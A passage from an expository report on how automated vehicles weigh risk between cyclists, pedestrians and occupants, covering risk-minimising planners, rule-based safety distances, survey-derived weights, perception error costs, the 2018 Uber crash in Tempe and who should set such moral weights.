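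Adding a maximum acceptable risk made a bigger difference. With a limit of 1 in 100,000, the combined planner's total fell from 15.21 to 12.00, but with a stricter limit of 1 in a million it rose to 12.73. Geisslinger attributes the rise to the fixed behaviour of the other road users, who will drive into a car that slows down or stops.

All these results come from simulation. TUM (2023) announced plans to test the software on the road with the university's research vehicle, EDGAR, but the dissertation reports no road test. Its prototype took 1.3 milliseconds to estimate the risk of each path on one core of a laptop processor. The planner chooses a new path every tenth of a second, so it could assess at most about 75 paths each time. Faster code or hardware would raise that number.

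### Kirchmair and Paulo's objection

Lando Kirchmair and Norbert Paulo criticised the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023), published in the same journal as the planner. According to Tolksdorf and colleagues, Kirchmair and Paulo object that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles directly oppose each other in certain situations. In *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (2025), Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues summarise the complaint as a lack of transparency about how the researchers selected the principles, how the planner resolves conflicts between them, and how its decisions fit the law and public expectations.

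The objection about context applies strongly to the term for worst possible harm. Geisslinger and colleagues trace this term to the philosopher John Rawls, but he proposed giving priority to the worst-off when people choose their society's basic institutions, not when a car chooses between two movements. The term also depends on the greatest possible injury, however unlikely, and the person who might suffer it need not be the one in most danger. In the cyclist example, the term would be nearly the same for both passes if the car drove at the same speed. A planner that used only this term caused almost as much harm as the one that ignored risk.

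The objection that the principles conflict is correct but less damaging. Anyone who cares about both totals and fairness will face conflicts, and a weighted sum at least resolves them in a way that outsiders can inspect. But using a weighted sum doesn't justify the choice of weights.

The planner's designers do not appear to have published a reply, but Geisslinger's dissertation, submitted in October 2023, defends the choice of principles. Geisslinger treats the conflicts as a reason to combine principles, since each one alone leads to choices that most people would find wrong. The dissertation also explains why the planner omits others. Selfishness and altruism both depend on knowing who is in the automated car, which Rawls's test of fairness rules out. Choosing at random could mean rejecting the path that looks best. Requiring consent is impossible because road users would have to be asked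 ten times a second.

Geisslinger also points out that for 80.6% of the survey's participants, some set of weights could reproduce all nine answers, compared with about 7% if people had answered at random. This shows that the participants answered consistently, but it is weaker evidence that the planner has the right principles. The questions varied only probability and harm, so someone who cared most about who caused the danger could not express that.

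### Strict priorities and fixed limits

In a weighted sum, enough of one consideration can always outweigh another. A strict priority order prevents this. The software compares paths on the most important consideration first and uses the next one only to break a tie, much as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before the second. Mathematicians call this lexicographic ordering, and Wang and colleagues (2020) built a planner on it.

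In the cyclist example, a planner that compares the highest individual risk first selects the wide pass. One that compares total risk first selects the close pass, and would do so even if the totals differed by only one part in a billion. Designers can reduce this sensitivity by treating nearly equal scores as ties, but they must then decide how small a difference counts as a tie, which is much like choosing a weight.

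Thornton and colleagues (2017) drew on deontology, the family of moral theories based on duties. In a planner, a duty naturally becomes a hard constraint and a goal becomes a cost. Whether a rule is written as a constraint or a cost can determine what the car does, as with the double yellow line in the interviews about overtaking a cyclist.

Constraints can also rule out every option the car has. In European Scientist's *Safer algorithm for self drive cars*, Franziska Poszler, one of the Munich planner's designers, said that an earlier approach had reached a dead end because many traffic situations offered no option that respected every ethical principle. The Munich planner avoids this problem by dropping to the next level when no path is valid.

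Mobileye's Responsibility-Sensitive Safety also relies on limits, but derives them from physics and assumptions about how people drive. For a car following another in the same lane, the smallest safe gap is:

gap = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)² ÷ (2 × b) − u² ÷ (2 × B)

Here v is the following car's speed, u is the speed of the car in front and t is the follower's response time. The formula assumes the worst case, in which the follower accelerates at a until it responds and then brakes only at b, while the car in front brakes as hard as it can, at B. If both cars are travelling at 72 km/h (20 metres per second), t is half a second, and a, b and B are 3, 4 and 8 metres per second squared, the gap must be at least 43 metres. If designers assume that the car in front can brake at no more than 6 metres per second squared, the minimum gap falls to 35 metres.

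The formula doesn't estimate injuries, so with the same assumptions it gives the same required gap behind a motorcycle as behind a lorry. If both ways of passing the cyclist respect the required distances, the rules allow both, and another part of the software must choose between them. The system therefore rules out dangerous paths, and a planner could combine it with any of the weights above.

Geisslinger warns that a car relying only on rules about responsibility might put avoiding blame ahead of avoiding crashes. The Munich planner instead gives less protection to someone who breaks a rule, but always gives them some.

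### Scoring paths by people's reasons

Suryana and colleagues start from what the people affected by a manoeuvre want, instead of from risk. They build on "meaningful human control", the idea that a machine's behaviour should respond to the reasons of the people involved. Their method scores candidate paths from an existing planner:

score = B × (w₁F₁ + w₂F₂ + … + wₙFₙ)

Each F measures, from 0 to 1, how well the path satisfies one person's reasons, averaged over time. Each w is that person's weight. B is a balance factor that falls as the weights become more unequal and reaches zero if anyone's weight is zero.

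The researchers tested this on a simulated version of the double-line problem from the expert interviews, with the cyclist riding at 5 km/h. A policymaker wants the car to stay in its lane, the driver wants to avoid delay, and the cyclist wants space and doesn't want a car close behind for long. The car can overtake with a small, medium or large gap, or stay behind.

With equal weights, overtaking with the smallest gap scored highest and staying behind scored lowest. The low score for staying behind matches the view of the experts who wanted the car to cross the line. The high score for the smallest gap is more worrying, and the formulas partly explain it. At any moment, passing one metre closer than the cyclist's comfort threshold lowers that part of the cyclist's score only from 1 to 0.82, and the overtaking is soon over, whereas following for a long time keeps lowering the scores of both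 the cyclist and the driver. The score does not include the probability or severity of a collision, so a planner using it would need a separate safety check.

The balance factor depends only on the weights, so for any given set of weights it multiplies every path's score by the same number. It therefore cannot change which path the planner chooses, unless someone's weight is zero, which makes every score zero. Designers can use it only to check whether their weights are lopsided.

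The method's main advantage is that it needs only the paths. Suryana and colleagues suggest that a regulator could use it to work out which priorities a car's choices imply, without seeing the company's source code. It would therefore suit learned driving systems, whose weights nobody can read. The results also show that a small change in the weights can abruptly switch the preferred path.

### Fitting the weights to people's choices

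In *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025) tried to get the weights directly from the public. They recruited 89 people at a Dutch university, most of them students, and excluded two who failed checks on their answers. Each participant chose 24 times between two outcomes of an automated car's decision, with the option to reject both. The outcomes differed in physical harm, psychological harm, the victim's responsibility, the victim's stage of life, the legality of the car's action and environmental damage.

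If only one outcome involves serious injury or death, the resulting goal function picks the other, as a strict priority order would. Otherwise, it adds up the weights of each outcome's features and picks the outcome with the higher sum. Gros and colleagues calculated these weights with a standard statistical model of choice, separately for severe and mild cases.

A simplified version of the model correctly predicted 63.8% of the participants' choices between the two outcomes, compared with 50% for guessing. Participants also agreed only modestly with each other, scoring 0.29 on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

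The individual weights would be dangerous in a car. In severe cases, the full model gives serious injury a weight of 0.455 and death −0.697, a difference of about 1.15. A severe breach of traffic law by the car has a weight of −1.87. Other things being equal, a car using this function would let someone die if the only way to reduce the harm to a serious injury were to break the law severely. Even the smallest penalty for an illegal action, 1.24, would be enough to produce this result.

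The participants almost certainly did not want that. All of them said that a car should always consider physical harm, and 21% said it should never consider legality. More likely, the model could not separate the features properly. In the severe cases, 13 pairs of its estimates were so strongly correlated that Gros and colleagues removed or merged several features before testing its predictions. Predicting a majority of survey answers therefore does not show that a function's weights are defensible.

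The function also includes weights for age, which the Munich planner excludes. These weights reflect participants' preference for sparing people who had not yet lived a full life, although the German ethics commission rejected decisions based on age.

### Risk from each road user's position

The collective planner of Tolksdorf and colleagues also minimises risk, but averages the risk from the automated car's position with the risk from other road users' positions. Both planners give less weight to risks further in the future. The researchers argue that the Munich planner uses only the car's position, and so misses differences between road users in injury and predictability. This criticism is right about predictability but unfair about injury, because the Munich harm model already gives a cyclist a higher harm value than the driver of the car that hits them.

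The collective planner's behaviour depends on how predictable the car is to others. In one simulated merge, it accelerated into a narrow gap between two vehicles when their drivers could predict its movement well. When they were less certain, it slowed and joined behind the second vehicle, where there was more room. At a T-junction, a planner that considered only the car's own risk turned in front of approaching traffic, while the collective planner let a vehicle pass first.

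Reducing other people's risk in this way slowed the car very little. Across the 547 T-junction scenes, the collective planner covered about 1% less distance than the self-interested one. A planner that took only the other road users' positions into account covered up to 11% less. In the merging scenes, the collective planner travelled slightly farther than the self-interested one when other drivers could predict the car's behaviour well.

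The collective planner has no term for equality, so with the invented risks in the cyclist example, it would choose the close pass, which has the lower total risk. It would move out only if considering what the cyclist can see changed its risk estimates, for instance because a cyclist who can't see a car approaching from behind might swerve into its path.

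## Why the weighing is hard to specify

In the simulations above, the planners had every cyclist's exact position, and the researchers supplied the harm scale and the weights. A car on a real street has to estimate from imperfect sensor data who is nearby, what they will do next and how badly a collision would hurt them. Errors in any of these estimates can shift risk from one person to another, just as a weight can. These errors are an argument against moral weights only if a car without stated weights would not make them.

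### Seeing who is there

Hölzer traces unequal treatment in a car's perception to three levels: sensors, data and algorithms. At the sensor level, children's small size is a problem. At the data level, the training images may include too few people of some kind for the software to learn to recognise them. At the algorithm level, developers who tune the software for a good average score may miss poor results for a small group unless they also break the results down by, say, skin tone or body size.

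In the roundtable by Koopman and colleagues, the engineer Philip Koopman said his team had found that a commonly used vision system had trouble with people in yellow raincoats and high-visibility vests. In long stretches of slightly noisy video, the system missed people whom any human viewer could plainly see. Koopman explained that such a system measures only how closely something resembles the people in its training data, so it is more likely to miss anyone who looks unusual. Wheelchair users are at particular risk because they seldom appear in randomly collected images.

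The weight a planner gives a person has no effect if the car doesn't detect them. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a planner counts everyone's injuries equally, but the car detects 98% of adults and only 90% of children in time to act. Over many encounters, children get about 8% less protection than adults, although no engineer chose that figure. A driving system trained on data could have the same gap if it used the same cameras, and so could a car that only follows traffic law. To close the gap, developers have to label children in the training data, even where the law forbids the car to choose between people by age.

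Poor sensing is a much better argument against weights for personal characteristics than against a weight for cyclists, because a car already has to tell cyclists from vans in order to drive. William Widen, a law professor in the same 2021 roundtable, had seen a system at Georgia Tech that let its user assign any risk weighting to any individual in a street scene. He suggested that people's phones could supply the personal details. Koopman replied that a demonstration might be close, but that doing this accurately, in real time and on every street was a long way off. In 2025, Hölzer still considered age and status beyond what current systems could detect.

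### Deciding what an object is

Perception software usually gives a probability for each possible label, and something has to turn those probabilities into a decision. The standard rule is to pick the most probable label. As Chan, Dardashti and colleagues (2022), in *What Should AI See?*, point out, this treats every mistake as equally bad. The alternative is to pick the label with the lowest expected cost:

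expected cost of a label = sum over possible true classes of (cost of using this label for that class × probability of that class)

Suppose the software gives a patch of the image a 90% chance of being road and a 10% chance of being a person. The standard rule labels it road. If missing a person costs 100 and a false alarm costs 1, the label "road" has an expected cost of 10 and the label "person" has an expected cost of 0.9, so the software reports a person. With only these two classes, the general rule is to report a person when

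probability of a person > 1 ÷ (1 + cost of missing a person ÷ cost of a false alarm)

A self-driving car treats an object as a person when the probability that it is one exceeds a threshold. That threshold is 50% if missing a person and braking for a shadow are equally bad, and about 1% if missing a person is 100 times as bad. With a lower threshold, the car misses fewer people but brakes for more shadows. Deciding how much worse one error is than the other is therefore a moral judgment, and the car applies it before the planner scores any paths.

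Chan and colleagues asked the public how much weight to give each kind of recognition error. Between June 2019 and November 2020, 520 people answered 5,045 questions in an online survey. Each question showed a street scene from a European city with one object highlighted, such as a pedestrian. Participants rated how bad it would be for the car to mistake that object for each of five other kinds of thing, on a scale from 1 (no worse than mistaking a car for a bus) to 1,000,000 (fatal). The researchers randomly assigned participants to imagine being either a passenger in the car or someone outside it.

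On average, people outside the car rated mistaking a person for road as about 320,000 times as bad as mistaking a car for a bus, while passengers rated it about 55,000 times as bad. Women rated it about 450,000 times as bad on average, and men about 40,000 times. Neither difference is likely to be due to chance. When Chan and colleagues randomly reshuffled the answers a million times, about 0.5% of the shuffles produced a larger overall difference between passengers and outsiders than the real one, and none produced a larger difference between women and men.

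The researchers then put each group's costs into a neural network that labels every pixel of an image, and counted how many people it overlooked. A person counted as overlooked if the network labelled no more than half of their pixels correctly. The two distances in the table are the braking distances they assumed for 50 and 30 km/h.

| Who set the costs | People overlooked within 46.5 m | People overlooked within 20.6 m | Pixels labelled "human" that were correct |
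|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | 13.5% | 9.4% | 85.0% |
| People outside the car | 15.4% | 10.0% | 86.2% |
| Men | 13.9% | 9.7% | 85.6% |
| Women | 15.2% | 9.9% | 86.0% |
| Standard rule | 18.9% | 11.0% | 88.2% |

With each group's costs, the network overlooked fewer people than it did with the standard rule, but it raised a few more false alarms. Within the longer distance, it overlooked 534 people with the passengers' costs, compared with 745 with the standard rule.

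The groups that gave missing a person the highest seriousness ratings ended up with networks that missed more people. They had also given higher ratings to other mistakes, including false alarms, and only the ratios between ratings affect the result. Someone who gives a missed person 100,000 and a false alarm 1,000 sets the threshold at about 1%. Someone who gives them 300,000 and 30,000 sounds more worried about pedestrians but sets it at about 9%. Chan and colleagues doubt that participants foresaw this and suggest that future surveys show people the consequences of their answers.

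The survey is good evidence that the public rejects equal costs, but a poor source of exact figures. Participants rated its difficulty at 3.04 out of 5, and some wrote that they couldn't make sense of the scale. Those who had to imagine being outside the car saw pictures taken from inside it. The test covered only one camera system, and a real car might catch some of these mistakes with radar or lidar, or avoid their effects when it plans a path. Chan and colleagues neither recommend nor advise against using the public's costs in cars.

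Leaving out how bad each mistake is doesn't avoid the problem, because the software's standard rule then treats all mistakes as equally bad. Mistaking a pedestrian for the road counts the same as mistaking the road for a pedestrian, which hardly anyone would choose on purpose. According to Chan and colleagues, none of the German, European or international ethics recommendations for automated driving explicitly mentions this.

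### False alarms and the crash in Tempe

The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 shows what can happen when developers make this trade without stating it. The pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe at about ten at night. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report on its investigation, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car was a modified Volvo with an operator in the driver's seat, and the road was dry and lit by street lamps.

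The car's radar first detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software classified her as a vehicle, then reclassified her several times. Each new label reset the tracking, according to *Blind Spot*, a summary of the findings, so the software did not recognise that she was moving into the car's path. Bus & Motorcoach News reports that it never correctly identified her as a pedestrian. Transport Topics' *Self-Driving Uber in Crash Wasn't Designed to See Jaywalkers* quotes the NTSB's finding that the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

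The software recognised that a collision was imminent little more than a second before the impact. Uber's developers had disabled the system's emergency braking and steering because those functions behaved erratically. The car, travelling at 40 mph, began to slow gradually and alerted its operator about 0.2 seconds before the impact. The operator had been looking away from the road.

Turning off erratic emergency braking is understandable, because a car that brakes hard for no reason can hurt the people inside it or cause the driver behind to hit it. But the choice moved risk from those people to anyone the car detected late. At 40 mph, a car covers about 21 metres in 1.2 seconds. If its brakes took a quarter of a second to build up force and then slowed it by 8 metres per second every second, it would hit someone 21 metres ahead at roughly 25 km/h instead of about 60. Davnall's figures suggest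 that the lower speed would greatly improve a pedestrian's chance of survival.

The developers could have written down the trade-off. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the system brakes hard unnecessarily 1,000 times for every real emergency, and that one in 10,000 of these false stops injures someone. Disabling emergency braking would then prevent 0.1 injuries from false stops for each real emergency. This is worthwhile only if the braking would prevent fewer than 0.1 injuries in a real emergency, or if the operator can be relied on to brake instead. WUNC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision, so Uber was depending heavily on an attentive operator.

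A moral weight in the planner would not have saved Herzberg. However heavily a planner weights pedestrians' safety, it can't protect a pedestrian if the software assigns zero probability to one being there. Uber later told the NTSB that its revised software would have identified her and started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact, Fortune (2019) reported. The improvement came from better perception and prediction. Still, if an engineer had been required to state how many injuries disabling the brakes would prevent and cause, they might have asked sooner what happens when someone crosses outside a crosswalk.

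### Small probabilities and unequal injuries

Even a car that identifies everyone correctly has to predict what they will do. Goodall describes a study from the early 2000s in which researchers at Virginia Tech fitted ordinary cars with sensors to record near misses. When a driver approached a stopped queue at high speed and then abruptly moved into a turning lane, the safe manoeuvre often looked exactly like a near crash. The researchers had to watch video of the driver's face for signs of alarm to tell the two apart. An automated car in the queue would have to make the same judgement before the manoeuvre ended.

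Errors in estimating small probabilities can easily cancel the effect of a moral weight. Suppose that moving away from a cyclist lowers the cyclist's risk of injury by 2 in 100 million and raises the risk to people in cars by 2.5 in 100 million. A planner that gives an injury to a cyclist 1.5 times the usual weight compares 3 with 2.5 and moves over. If its prediction software estimates the reduction in the cyclist's risk as 1 in 100 million instead of 2, the planner compares 1.5 with 2.5 and stays where it is. The weight would then have to be above 2.5 for the planner to move over, as its designers intended.

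If the software underestimates everyone's risk by half, its comparison between the cyclist and the people in cars stays the same. But the software also weighs risk against delay, so it would accept only half as much delay to protect anyone. Checking the weights alone would not reveal this error.

Crash records can reveal some of these errors in ordinary driving. If a fleet's software predicts 5 injured cyclists a year and 10 are injured, the probability of seeing at least that many by chance is about 3%. Crash dilemmas are too rare for such a check. While the risk estimates could be wrong by a factor of two, there is little point in debating fine differences in weight, such as whether an injury to a cyclist should count 1.5 or 1.6 times as much. These errors don't justify omitting the weight, since a planner with no stated moral weights uses the same faulty probabilities, and a learned driver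 has a similar problem because dangerous events are rare in its training data.

The planner also needs a scale for harm, and there is no agreed scale for comparing death with a lasting injury. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately declined to decide which is worse, but their harm formula in effect counts them equally, because it estimates the chance of an injury that is serious or worse. It would therefore favour a path with a 9% chance of causing a death over one with a 10% chance of causing a serious injury that heals. Such cases should be rare, because the formula works from the change in speed, and a more violent collision is more likely to cause either harm.

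Leaving out a scale of harm makes the problem worse, because a planner that minimises only the number of collisions counts a scratched bumper and a dead pedestrian equally. The American government puts a price on preventing a death, which shows that a disputed scale can still be usable.

### Working out who is at fault

The Munich planner gives less weight to the risk of someone who created the danger, so the car has to judge fault within moments. Suppose 1 in 100 cyclists entering a junction has run a red light. The car identifies every cyclist who did, but it also misreads the signal for 2 in 100 of those who had a green light. Out of 10,000 cyclists, it correctly blames 100 and wrongly blames 198. About two-thirds of the cyclists whose risk it gives less weight have done nothing wrong, even though it judges 98% of all cyclists correctly.

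The legal question can be unclear even when the car sees everything. *An Ontology-based Approach Towards Traceable Behavior Specifications in Automated Driving* (2024) gives the example of a pedestrian's "crossing intention", a legal concept that engineers must interpret before software can use it. Someone looking at a phone at the kerb may or may not intend to cross. The paper proposes that engineers record how they interpreted each such term, so others can challenge the interpretation if the car behaves badly.

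The difficulty of judging fault is mainly a problem for explicit weighing, because a planner that ignores fault doesn't have to judge it. But it is an objection only to weighing responsibility, and a planner can leave that out and still count everyone's risk, or give extra protection to whoever is in most danger. Cars without a stated weight aren't entirely free of the problem either. Uber's software contained no penalty for jaywalkers, but its design didn't take them into account, so it protected them less than people at a crosswalk.

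### Rules written for people

A regulator needs to know what behaviour is acceptable before it can approve a car's behaviour. Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair (2025), in *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, Not to Humans*, argue that European Union and German rules don't make this clear. They examine what the law requires of an automated car in three traffic scenarios where ethical, legal and practical claims conflict. They conclude that the rules are incomplete and exceptionally vague, and that they disregard how the software works, since it perceives the car's surroundings imprecisely and predicts them only as probabilities.

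The rules use abstract language meant for human readers, while a car runs on logic and numbers, so somebody has to convert one into the other. Sütfeld and colleagues argue that this conversion is so ambiguous that the rules don't meaningfully guide or limit the car. If regulators don't do the conversion, manufacturers will have to, and private companies will then be making ethical decisions that affect public safety. The researchers consider this unacceptable and want regulators to write rules that address the code.

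Other sources contain similar ambiguities. Under a United Nations rule quoted by Geisslinger and colleagues, an automated vehicle "shall not cause any non-tolerable risk". The German ethics commission wanted cars to pose "as little risk as possible" to vulnerable road users. Chan and colleagues object that this phrase describes a minimum, when the task is to balance several goals. The UN condition that a swerve must be at least as safe as braking doesn't specify how sure the car must be. It is unclear, for example, whether a car may swerve if it estimates the risk of swerving at 1.0% and the risk of braking at 1.1%, and either figure could be wrong by half a percentage point.

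Human drivers manage with equally vague rules. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (2023) explains that this works because the examiner in a driving test interprets Britain's Highway Code and checks the learner against that interpretation. Replacing the word "driver" with "autonomous system" throughout the Code would keep the ambiguity but provide no examiner to resolve it.

Some of the rules do limit cars in meaningful ways. A ban on weighing people by personal characteristics is easy to follow, and the UN condition against hitting a third party clearly excludes some swerves. The argument that the rules don't limit cars is stronger where they call for a balance, because a balance requires a number. Hölzer, citing the same paper, says that testing a car that learns from experience would require "a precise definition of what constitutes ethically acceptable behavior", and that nobody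 has yet found one.

Any automated car is hard to approve without a definition of which priorities are acceptable. The problem is worse when the weighing is implicit. A regulator can at least compare a stated weight with a target, but if no weight is stated, the regulator must first infer the car's priorities from its behaviour and then judge whether they are acceptable.

### Where a learned driver could carry a weight

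Nobody can look inside an end-to-end network and edit how much cyclists' safety counts in its decisions, but developers make several choices around the network that could serve the same purpose.

Developers choose the driving recordings that a self-driving car learns from. The car copies the habits of the drivers in them, including speeding, and *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* objects that the car's designers would in effect be legalising those habits without a vote. Developers could instead discard some recordings, such as every one in which a driver passes within 1.5 metres of a cyclist. The car would then learn to leave more room. The 1.5-metre minimum would be a stated moral rule, but it would appear only in the program that selects the training data, not in the car.

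Developers can also penalize some mistakes more heavily than others during training. Chan and colleagues list such class weights among the places where ethical choices enter a perception network, and Hölzer suggests giving extra weight to rare cases so that they have enough influence on what the software learns.

Developers can set a weight most directly in the rewards for reinforcement learning, which Nebot and Berrio Perez describe. In principle, they could subtract 1 point for each second of delay and 2 million for each injury, as in the parked van example. But with an injury risk of 2 in a million, a million simulated passes would produce only about two injuries, far too few to learn from. Developers therefore have to penalise something more common, such as near misses.

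That substitution can change the moral weights. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 2,000 near misses between cars would lead to an injury in real traffic, and 1 in 500 between a car and a cyclist. To value each injury at 2 million points, developers would have to deduct 1,000 points for a near miss with a car and 4,000 for one with a cyclist. If they deduct 1,000 for both, which looks fair, they value a cyclist's injury at only 500,000 points, a quarter as much as an injury in a car.

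Finally, developers can put a weight in a layer that checks the network's output, such as Waymo's. That layer could also rank the acceptable paths by how they distribute risk. This would give engineers a number they could read and change, but it would work only if the network proposed a good range of paths. If every proposed path passes close to the cyclist, the layer can't choose one that leaves more room.

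A weight used in training may not affect the car's driving as intended. In the roundtable, Koopman said machine learning can hide what the designers wanted, which makes it hard to know whether they have run the right tests. Marilyn Wolf, an engineer on the same panel, added that a tiny change in the input can completely change the output, so good behaviour in one scene is weaker evidence of good behaviour in similar scenes than it would be for a conventional control system. Developers would have to measure how much room the finished car gives cyclists across many variations of the same street. The method that Suryana and colleagues proposed in 2025 for inferring priorities from a car's paths could help.

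It is therefore hard to find a moral weight by inspecting learned driving software, but easier to choose a weight and test for its effects. Developers who choose no weight still select the training recordings and set the rewards, and in doing so they can accidentally undervalue cyclists, as in the near-miss example.

### Lawsuits and people who step out

A company may prefer to leave its moral weights unstated even if it could specify them well. A file that set one injury equal to 2 million seconds of delay would help a lawyer suing on behalf of an injured pedestrian. Koopman warned in the roundtable that managing financial risk differs from managing safety, because a company has an incentive to keep a dangerous design if a safer one costs more than settling the expected lawsuits. Koopman's example was the Ford Pinto, a 1970s car whose fuel tank could catch fire in rear-end collisions. A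 jury might see little difference between that kind of calculation and an honest attempt to decide how much a car should slow down.

This is a disadvantage of explicit weighing, but leaving the choices unstated doesn't protect a company from scrutiny. After the Tempe crash, Fortune reported that Uber's self-driving unit had no standalone safety division and no formal safety plan. A written weight with good reasons behind it might also help a company show that it took care. How courts would treat such a document is uncertain, so a cautious legal department may prefer not to create one.

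People could also cheat if the stated weights depended on who someone is. Koopman imagined cars that recognised hospital staff by their scrubs and gave them extra protection. Other pedestrians would soon start wearing "safety scrubs" to get the same protection. Weights that ignore personal characteristics avoid this problem.

Pedestrians might also learn to step in front of automated cars because they know the cars will stop. Geisslinger and colleagues consider this a possible future problem and suggest that their responsibility term could help prevent it. The term would probably be a weak deterrent. If the planner treats an injury as equal to 2 million seconds of delay and halves this for someone who steps out illegally, the injury still counts as 1 million seconds. Braking takes only a few seconds, so the car will still brake to avoid a near-certain injury, and the pedestrian will get across.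 A car with no stated weights that reliably brakes for people would be just as easy to exploit.

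## Who should set the weights

Someone has to decide what a car's priorities should be before a regulator can check them. One such decision is how much weight to give an injury to a cyclist compared with the same injury to someone in a car. On the faster roads in the earlier example, the car's position in its lane depended on whether this weight was above or below 1.5. The manufacturer, the car's owner, the public (through surveys) or a legislature could choose the weight.

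### The manufacturer

bidt, a Bavarian institute that studies digital transformation, points out that companies must program the principles behind a car's decisions in advance. That holds whoever chooses the weights. Companies also know the errors of their own sensors and predictions better than outsiders do. If crash records showed that a weight wasn't protecting cyclists as intended, a company could change it across its fleet within weeks, while a legislature might take years.

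A manufacturer has an incentive to favour the people inside the car, because its money comes from them. In the earlier table of lane positions, a company that cared only about injuries in cars would keep its cars in the centre of the lane, which prevents 5 injuries a year to people in cars but causes 10 more to cyclists. Lawsuits and bad publicity would discourage this, but probably not very much, because an injured cyclist could seldom prove that 20 cm of lane position caused the injury.

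Human drivers also favour themselves, but bidt notes that a programmed priority is repeated in every car that shares it. Most of the Swiss engineers wanted an outside framework, and Sütfeld and colleagues consider it unacceptable for private companies to make these choices by default. These are good reasons not to give manufacturers the final decision, but they don't rule out letting a manufacturer propose a weight and defend it.

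### A personal setting for the owner

A car could instead let its owner set the weights. Geisslinger and colleagues describe a 2017 proposal by Contissa and others for an "ethical knob", which the user can set anywhere between altruist and egoist. The idea appeals to anyone who thinks morality permits more than one answer in a dilemma. In an example from Gogoll and Müller, an old couple who feel they have lived a full life might be willing to sacrifice themselves, while a father might decide that his car should never sacrifice him.

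Gogoll and Müller use game theory to argue against personal settings. As an invented example, suppose that turning the knob to "egoist" lowers an owner's yearly risk of death by 1 in a million and raises the combined risk to everyone else by 3 in a million. Every owner gains by turning it, whatever the others do. But if all the owners in a town turn it, each owner's risk falls by 1 in a million because of their own car and rises by an average of 3 in a million because of everyone else's, a net increase of 2 in a million. Gogoll and Müller conclude that one mandatory setting would be best for society as a whole.

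Contissa and colleagues suggest charging a higher insurance premium for settings that favour the passenger. This would discourage some owners from choosing them, but it would also let richer owners buy safety at greater risk to pedestrians, who have no say in the setting.

The old couple have a much better claim to a personal setting than the father does, because they would be giving up their own protection, while he would be taking it from other people. A rule could therefore let owners make their cars more altruistic than the standard setting but never more selfish. Even this would be awkward, because the couple can't consent on behalf of a grandchild in the back seat, and a robotaxi would need the agreement of everyone on board.

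### The public's preferences

Surveys could also give people outside the car a say. Paulo and Kirchmair (2025), in *Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, argue that lay people's moral preferences should inform regulation. As Hölzer summarises their book, they reason that moral theory is meant to guide action, so the people it guides must be able to understand and use it. They don't think morality comes only from academic theory, or that it is simply whatever most people believe. They want a broad public debate about how to allocate risk in traffic, with philosophers helping to formulate principles, spell out their implications and criticise them.

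The philosopher John Harris gave the most hostile response to this kind of research, calling the Moral Machine "useless". He compared it to settling whether the world is flat by asking people which answer they would prefer. Paulo and colleagues reply that majority preferences already shape the law in democracies, within constitutional limits. They also deny that philosophers have more reliable moral intuitions than lay people. The order and wording of cases influence people's judgements at every level of philosophical expertise that researchers have tested so far.

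That second reply removes one reason for preferring philosophers' intuitions, but it doesn't show that a survey can reveal what is right. Philosophers also offer arguments, which other people can check. A stronger reason to ask the public is that everyone on the road bears the risk, and so has a claim to be consulted even without special insight into ethics.

To combine the two sources, Paulo and Kirchmair use collective reflective equilibrium in practice, a method that Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane proposed in 2021. It adapts for policy John Rawls's idea that people should adjust their general principles and their judgements about particular cases until the two fit together.

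1. Researchers choose the moral theories to include. Savulescu and colleagues prefer theories that philosophers still take seriously after decades of criticism, though they also want to draw on widely shared public values.
2. They filter the public's preferences, which the method calls "laundering". This means discarding answers that reflect bias or a poorly designed survey, such as one that doesn't let people choose equal treatment.
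3. They compare possible policies. The more a policy reflects the filtered preferences and the better it fits the theories, the more support it has.

Paulo and Kirchmair add human rights as a tie-breaker, using age as their example. The public is divided on whether a car should consider age, as the Moral Machine and Bigman and Gray's experiments showed. Moral theories are divided too. Kant's ethics forbids distinctions based on personal features, while a utilitarian might save younger people because they have more life ahead of them. Human rights include a right to equality, and most legal systems ban age discrimination, so the tie-breaker favours ignoring age.

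The method partly answers the objection that people's preferences don't show what is right, because a popular policy can still fail on the theories or on human rights. But Hölzer argues that Paulo and Kirchmair leave the balance between preferences and theories largely unspecified. Their method risks merely adding two scores together, whereas in Rawls's version principles and judgements change in response to each other.

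In a hypothetical example, 80% of the public supports a policy that fits one of three leading moral theories, and 55% supports a second policy that fits all three. If public support and theory count equally, the second policy scores about 78 out of 100 and the first about 57. The first wins only if public support makes up more than about 73% of the score. Someone who uses both to set a car's weights therefore also has to decide how much each should count.

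Hölzer also doubts that the tie-breaker adds much. Kant's ethics already prohibits discrimination, so appealing to human rights may count the same argument twice. Human rights can also rule out a policy without identifying the best of those that remain. They may not settle the cyclist's weight, for example, because neither counting a cyclist's injury once nor counting it 1.5 times obviously violates anyone's human rights.

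Preferences also differ between countries, and Hölzer asks whether each would need its own version of the software. Building these versions should not be very difficult, since cars already have to follow different traffic laws in different countries. It is harder to justify protecting an elderly pedestrian less on one side of a border than on the other. This objection is strongest for age, sex and status, on which the Moral Machine found large regional differences. It is weaker for ordinary risks, because Krügel and Uhl found similar attitudes in all eight countries they studied.

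Paulo and colleagues themselves argue that a majority verdict deserves little weight when it is directed against an identifiable minority. Their example is a population that is 70% elderly voting on whether cars should save the elderly or the young. Cyclists are an identifiable minority in most places. If nine people in ten travel by car and vote for their own safety, they will choose the lane position that injures more cyclists. A plain vote would therefore be a poor way to set the cyclist's weight, but surveys can still help if they ask people to choose without knowing whether they will be in the car or on the bicycle.

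Paulo and colleagues add that preferences may change as automated cars become normal, so a programmed response that people accept in 2023 might be unacceptable by 2033. Any weight based on a survey would need regular review.

### The legislature

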